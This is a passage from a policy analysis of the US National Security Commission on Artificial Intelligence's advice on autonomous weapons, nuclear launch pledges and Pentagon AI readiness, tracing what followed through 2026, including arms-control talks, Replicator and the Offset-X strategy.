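The commissioners were open to narrower agreements. They accepted that states might one day regulate specific technologies if they could verify compliance, and asked the government to fund research on verification. One idea was that weapons would keep records that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check. The commissioners also proposed common standards with allies, features to stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming the weapons, and talks with Russia and China. The talks might produce an agreement on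 autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and "automated escalation tripwires" that would prevent a conflict from escalating without human intervention. Klare reported that the idea for the tripwires came from the arms control experts who advised the commission.

### The nuclear pledge

NSCAI urged the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify these pledges, which appears to contradict the argument about verification. They thought the pledges could still be stabilising in what they called "a classic prisoner's dilemma", because a country confident that its rivals were not building risky launch systems would have less reason to build one itself.

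That reasoning fits a different game, the assurance game. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to country A and the second is its value to country B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B keeps human control | B automates launch |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A automates launch** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

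If A expects B to keep human control, A does best to keep it too, because an automated system might start a war by mistake. If A expects B to automate, A does better to automate as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, automating alone would be worth 4 to A and joint restraint only 3, so A would automate even if it were confident that B would not. Repeated play can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if each side can see when the other cheats.

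In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that B keeps human control. Restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to A, and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. A pledge from B helps if it raises A's estimate of *p* past that point. But it may not raise the estimate much, because a country that secretly meant to automate would still want its rival to hold back, and so would have a reason to pledge falsely.

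The commissioners had a better defence than the one they offered. They believed that autonomous weapons would help a country even if its rivals had none, so a country could gain by cheating on a ban, and verification would matter more than it does for a pledge to keep nuclear launches under human control. Secret violations of a weapons ban could also cause the United States to lose battles, whereas a false Russian nuclear pledge would do it little harm, because it kept the launch decision with its president even though, according to reports the commissioners cited, Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch.

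The distinction does not cover every autonomous weapon. Some might react so fast or so unpredictably that they also endanger their owner, and an unverifiable pledge could be useful for those. The commissioners were also inconsistent about political pressure. They argued that a weapons treaty would put no pressure on Russia and China, but they proposed a "strong international pressure campaign" if those two countries refused the nuclear pledge. If pressure can work for the nuclear pledge, it should also have some effect for a weapons treaty.

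### How much depends on offset thinking

Most of the report's case against a ban does not depend on the idea of an offset. A country that wanted only to keep up with its rivals would face the same problems of definition and verification, and the same fear of being the only one to comply. In November 2019, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the commissioners justified work on autonomous operations "in light of the choices being made by our strategic competitors", which is also an argument for keeping up.

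Offset thinking matters more to the estimate of what the United States would lose under a ban. In December 2020 CNAS published a draft concept for fighting with "human-machine collaborative battle networks". Anyone who expects such networks to give the United States its next advantage will think a ban would hurt the country more than its rivals. Hasik had suggested that smart autonomous weapons might instead help China more. If so, the United States would gain from a ban that everyone obeyed. The commissioners did not have to settle this question, because they did not believe everyone would obey a ban.

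### What followed, to December 2026

The United States and China both moved towards the nuclear pledge. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. China's agreement was an advance, because the commissioners had reported that Chinese representatives were hesitant about such a commitment in unofficial talks. The commitment still cannot be verified, as the commissioners had expected, and Russia was not part of it.

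When the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, it kept the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and set up a working group to support the senior reviews. Paul Scharre, in the annotated text published by CNAS (2023), said this put "the bureaucratic machinery in place". Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, still urged the department to codify new principles on certification, authority, restriction and accountability.

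Support for regulation at the United Nations grew well beyond the 30 or so countries that wanted a ban in 2021. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the backing for one General Assembly resolution, although voting for it commits a state to much less than a ban would. In August 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a legally binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

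Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that on 5 September, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. This greatly weakened the commissioners' first reason. The article also quotes Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group, which named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of treaty negotiations, and Brazil, Ireland and Norway as the leading supporters. In 2021 the commissioners had noted that no treaty ally of the United States backed a ban. Norway, a NATO member, was now pressing for talks on binding rules, so the division among allies that they feared had begun.

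The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, did not open those negotiations. The strongest resistance came from the United States and Russia, according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former verification official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. At Russia's insistence, they dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any single state can block a consensus, so supporters may take the treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions through the Oslo Process. The commissioners had expected Russia to sign a treaty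 and cheat, but their prediction remains untested because Russia has so far chosen to weaken the text instead.

A dispute with the AI company Anthropic has raised doubts about the judgment that Pentagon procedures are enough. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models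 was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The commissioners had relied on the Pentagon's commitment to its own rules on autonomous weapons, but the government refused to give a supplier any binding assurance about such weapons. The refusal is not evidence that the Pentagon broke those rules, since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review. A government also has good reason not to let a supplier decide how its forces fight. Without a binding assurance, however, limits on these weapons depend more on the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

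## What "AI-ready by 2025" meant and how far it was met

Although the commissioners trusted the Pentagon's procedures for autonomous weapons, they thought the department was badly prepared to use AI in general. "AI-ready" described that preparation, not a level of fighting power, and a military could meet the standard without owning any autonomous weapons. In its summary of chapter 3, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence defined an AI-ready department as one whose personnel had "baseline digital literacy" and the software and infrastructure to use AI in training, exercises and operations. Work told the March 2021 hearing that being AI-ready meant having "the foundation in place for the widespread integration of AI across the force".

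The commissioners thought the foundations were necessary but not sufficient. The same summary warns that American forces would still be at a disadvantage in battle if they had the technology but kept their old ways of fighting. Without the foundations, FedScoop reported from the January draft, the Pentagon had little or no chance of achieving Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services in one battle network.

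The goal of being AI-ready by 2025 came without a standard for judging whether the Pentagon had met it. The commissioners asked the Pentagon to write its own "AI and digital readiness performance goals" by the end of 2021, and Work wanted them by the end of the fiscal year, three months sooner. The commissioners borrowed the idea from the readiness measures that Congress already uses to judge whether forces are prepared to fight. Pentagon officials knew the units and could choose sensible measures, but the department would then be setting the standard for its own performance. If it set no goals, nobody could say in 2025 whether it was AI-ready.

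### What the commissioners wanted done

At the April 2021 briefing, transcribed by Rev, Work grouped the proposals under leadership, resources and adoption. He started with leadership because he thought each subordinate department would decide for itself what an AI priority meant unless someone at the top rewarded those that complied and penalised those that did not.

Work proposed a steering committee with three chairs: the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second-ranking military officer) and the principal deputy director of national intelligence. They would find funding where it was missing, remove bureaucratic obstacles, coordinate the work of the military and the intelligence agencies, and oversee a technology annex to the National Defense Strategy, the document that sets the Pentagon's priorities. NSCAI (2020) had proposed a classified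 annex in July 2020. Work complained that the Pentagon's last list of priorities had ten technologies, and "when you have 10 things as your priorities, you have no priorities". In written answers to the House Armed Services Committee, Schmidt said the annex should match technologies to military problems and direct money to them. Louie also wanted an unclassified version, so that companies would know what to work on.

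Work also wanted the Pentagon's research chief to co-chair the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the group of senior officers who approve the requirements for new weapons. He worried that the council could approve a ship or an aircraft that had no way to exchange data with an AI system, and that adding the connection later would be expensive.

Under resources, the commissioners proposed a shared digital platform with cloud storage, data, trained models, software and computing power, so that each team could build on what others had done. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) had already started a narrower version, the Joint Common Foundation. The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon to spend 3.4 per cent of its budget on science and technology, the early research done before developing a particular weapon. Schmidt noted that the Defense Science Board and a congressional task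 force had recommended the same share. The commissioners wanted annual spending on AI research to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021).

To get AI adopted, Work wanted an AI team at each combatant command, a headquarters that directs American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. The teams would work beside the people whose problems they were trying to solve, and some members would deploy with them. He advised the Pentagon to buy commercial software for its office work because he saw no reason to do much research in that area. A dedicated fund would help small AI companies cross the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a large order, in which many run out of money.

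Commissioner Mignon Clyburn told the hearing that the lack of military careers in digital fields was "arguably, the single most important issue impeding modernization". Many experts the commission had interviewed at the start had since left the government because they could not keep working on AI there. The commissioners proposed a Digital Service Academy, a free university whose graduates would have to work for the government for five years, and estimated that starting it would cost $40 million.

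The commissioners were much vaguer about what to give up. Representative Seth Moulton asked whether the Pentagon could pay for the plan without taking money from older weapons. Schmidt answered that the commissioners had not named any system to retire, but had said the Pentagon should get rid of a weapon if connecting it to AI would cost too much or work too badly. That test is reasonable, but they left the services to apply it to their own ships and aircraft.

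### Learning from the Third Offset

Work had tried to change the Pentagon once before, when he created the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel in late 2014 to push through the Third Offset. According to Gentile and colleagues, some 15 to 20 senior people met every quarter, led by the deputy secretary, the vice chairman and the principal deputy director of national intelligence. The commissioners later chose the same three offices to chair their steering committee. Gentile and colleagues also describe a working group of colonels and civilians, the Breakfast Club, which met twice a month at 8:30 in the morning to prepare the panel's business.

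Many attendees at first thought they could wait for the initiative to pass, as others had. The services resisted most strongly because they feared that paying for new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. Jim McCarthy, a retired naval officer who had worked on the Navy's budget, told the RAND researchers that the Navy agreed it needed to modernise, but it also had to run its existing fleet, which left little money unless it was willing to "stop doing something".

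Work therefore looked for small successes. An office in Silicon Valley offered technology companies contracts in about 60 days. Another office found new uses for existing weapons and adapted the SM-6 air-defence missile so it could also sink ships. That office's budget rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven, which used AI to search drone footage from Iraq and Syria.

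Work left that July. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the panel once, and it last met in the summer of 2018. Gentile and colleagues still consider the Third Offset a success in one respect, because the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of its ideas. But they found no set of capabilities that had offset China's or Russia's during the effort's short life. Much of their evidence comes from interviews with people who ran the effort and had reason to think well of it. One of them, former vice chairman Paul Selva, was less confident that the ideas would last. They were in a strategy document but had not become part of the institution, so a later secretary could drop them unintentionally.

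The 2025 goal looks like an attempt to fix that weakness. The commissioners wanted to essentially recreate Work's panel and add deadlines, a document that would direct spending, and a research budget that did not depend on one official's enthusiasm. It is only an inference that Work's experience shaped this plan, but the match between the three chairs is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The goal also differed from the Third Offset in other ways. Work had started with a particular military problem, Chinese and Russian missiles, and looked for technology to solve it. An AI-ready department would be better at almost everything, including administrative tasks such as payroll. The commissioners hoped that the technology annex would identify specific military problems. They corrected faults in how the Third Offset was run, but avoided its hardest political problem, which was deciding which weapons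 to cut. The services had resisted Work most on that issue.

### The record to the end of 2025

Lieutenant General Groen, the JAIC's director, gave an encouraging first report in April 2021. He said that close to a hundred of the recommendations concerned the military, and that the Pentagon was already acting on about half of them "to a significant degree". It had no plan yet for a second group, because it lacked time and staff, and it needed to study the rest. He could not think of any that it disagreed with. However, he was describing activity rather than results, and the commissioners wanted to give his office a larger role.

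Congress did not order the Pentagon to set objectives and measures for AI and digital readiness until the defense act of December 2021, and it allowed another year to set them. The Pentagon has not published a scorecard that outsiders could use to check whether it met the 2025 goal.

The commissioners got much of the leadership structure they wanted, but later lost part of it. Congress had already acted on their advice to have the JAIC report to the deputy secretary. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC with its data office and a team of software specialists to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which kept that reporting line. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the research chief. The move brought AI closer to the Pentagon's other technology work but ended the direct reporting line to the deputy secretary, which Work had called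 "a very good first step".

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up an innovation steering group in 2021 and later led it with the vice chairman, but without an intelligence official as the third chair. Work had mocked an earlier list of ten technology priorities, but in 2022 the research chief named 14 critical technology areas instead of a short list. Her successor cut them to six, including applied AI, in November 2025. Congress made the research chief the requirements council's chief technical adviser but not its co-chair. The co-chair's seat lost most of its importance in August 2025, when the Pentagon stopped the council from reviewing most of the services' requirements.

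Funding fell furthest short of the commission's targets. In its request for fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI, less than a quarter of the $8 billion the commission recommended. It asked for $17.2 billion for science and technology, about 2 per cent of its $850 billion budget; the target of 3.4 per cent would have required about $29 billion. The AI figure is imprecise, because officials disagree about what counts as AI and some of the spending is secret or hidden in weapons programmes, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of $6 billion. The next year, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy, but most of that was for drones and other unmanned vehicles, so it doesn't show that the research target was met late. It does suggest that the Pentagon funds things it can field more readily than foundational work.

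The Pentagon made piecemeal progress on the shared platform. In December 2022 it awarded cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four companies whose executives had sat on the commission. The award shows how closely the commissioners' advice matched their companies' business, but it does not prove that they steered the contracts to their employers, because the Pentagon had been trying to buy a cloud for the whole department since 2017.

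The Pentagon's buying of AI remained disorganised. Inside Defense reported in June 2023 that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had found no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and warned that the "fragmented approach" risked waste. According to Airforce Technology, the auditors found no concrete plan or timetable for producing such guidance. That December, the GAO added that the Pentagon had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce, so it could not know how many more people it needed. In April 2026, after examining 13 purchases by the Pentagon and three other agencies, the GAO recommended that all four systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, and they agreed. The Pentagon would presumably have been doing this already if it had laid its foundations for AI by 2025.

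Adoption went better. In June 2021, within months of the proposal, Hicks announced that data and AI specialists would go to all 11 combatant commands. In 2022 Congress provided $100 million to help small companies put their products into production. The Pentagon's research chief ran the programme, as the commissioners had wanted for their fund, but it was also open to technologies other than AI. Project Maven continued after the Third Offset ended, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its main contract for Maven software to about $1.3 billion.

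Commercial AI reached most Pentagon offices only in December 2025, when the department opened GenAI.mil, a website through which its staff can use commercial models. The department's chief technology officer, cited in *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), put the number of users at 80,000 that month and 1.5 million by June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. Service members had been using such tools to write appraisals and award citations. Work had recommended commercial software for this sort of office task. Access on this scale is real progress, but it is little evidence of whether the same people could use AI in a war.

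Congress never created the Digital Service Academy. The Army established a career field for AI officers in December 2025, more than four years after Clyburn called the lack of such careers the main obstacle. These delays fit the explanation in the Atlantic Council's *Eye to Eye in AI* (2022), which blamed slow adoption on the Pentagon's bureaucracy, outdated contracting and risk-averse culture.

The fairest verdict is that the Pentagon had partly met the goal by the end of 2025.

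### Replicator and the 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's most ambitious attempt to field autonomous systems in these years was Replicator, which Hicks announced in August 2023. She promised several thousand cheap drones and other autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. Replicator was an offset in the plainest sense, meant to counter a specific advantage of a specific rival by a deadline. Unlike the 2025 goal, it also had a numerical target that anyone could check.

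By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems to the Pentagon, not the thousands it had aimed for. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command. Because the shortfall was visible, Congress had something to act on. The programme also supports the commissioners' view that foundations matter, since thousands of drones are of limited use without the software and networks to control them together.

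On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, including one to develop ways of fighting with and against drone swarms, another to build AI agents for planning and managing battles, and GenAI.mil. He also wanted users to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board to waive internal rules that slowed the work. Work had asked for the same pressure from the top five years earlier, but Hegseth wanted visible projects quickly, whereas the commissioners had wanted the foundations first. Hegseth's need for a board to remove barriers suggests that many of the old ones were still there.

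### Offset-X

After the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private body that continued much of the commission's work. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director and Work's former aide, became its chief executive. SCSP did not need 15 commissioners to agree, and it openly used the offset label. It proposed a strategy called Offset-X in 2022, published a fuller version in 2023, and released a revision in September 2025.

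Offset-X has the military purpose that the 2025 goal lacked. SCSP (2022) wanted the armed forces to "circumvent China's military advancements and concepts of operation" and regain the freedom to send forces into the Indo-Pacific. Work had started from nearly the same problem in 2014. SCSP also made familiar proposals for small, dispersed units connected by networks, closer teamwork between people and machines, and software that American forces could improve faster than their opponents. It added equipment that allies could share and defences against enemy autonomous systems.

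Work served on SCSP's board of advisers but did not write Offset-X, so the paper is not a statement of his own views. Its similarity to his Third Offset is evidence of his influence on the people around Schmidt.

According to George Washington University, SCSP has also returned to organisation, proposing a Digital Warfare Corps, in effect a new service of technical specialists, and a command that would develop and fund new ways of fighting. SCSP would reserve 1 per cent of defence spending for an innovation fund. With a budget of $850 billion, that would be $8.5 billion a year, slightly more than the commissioners had wanted for AI research but did not get.
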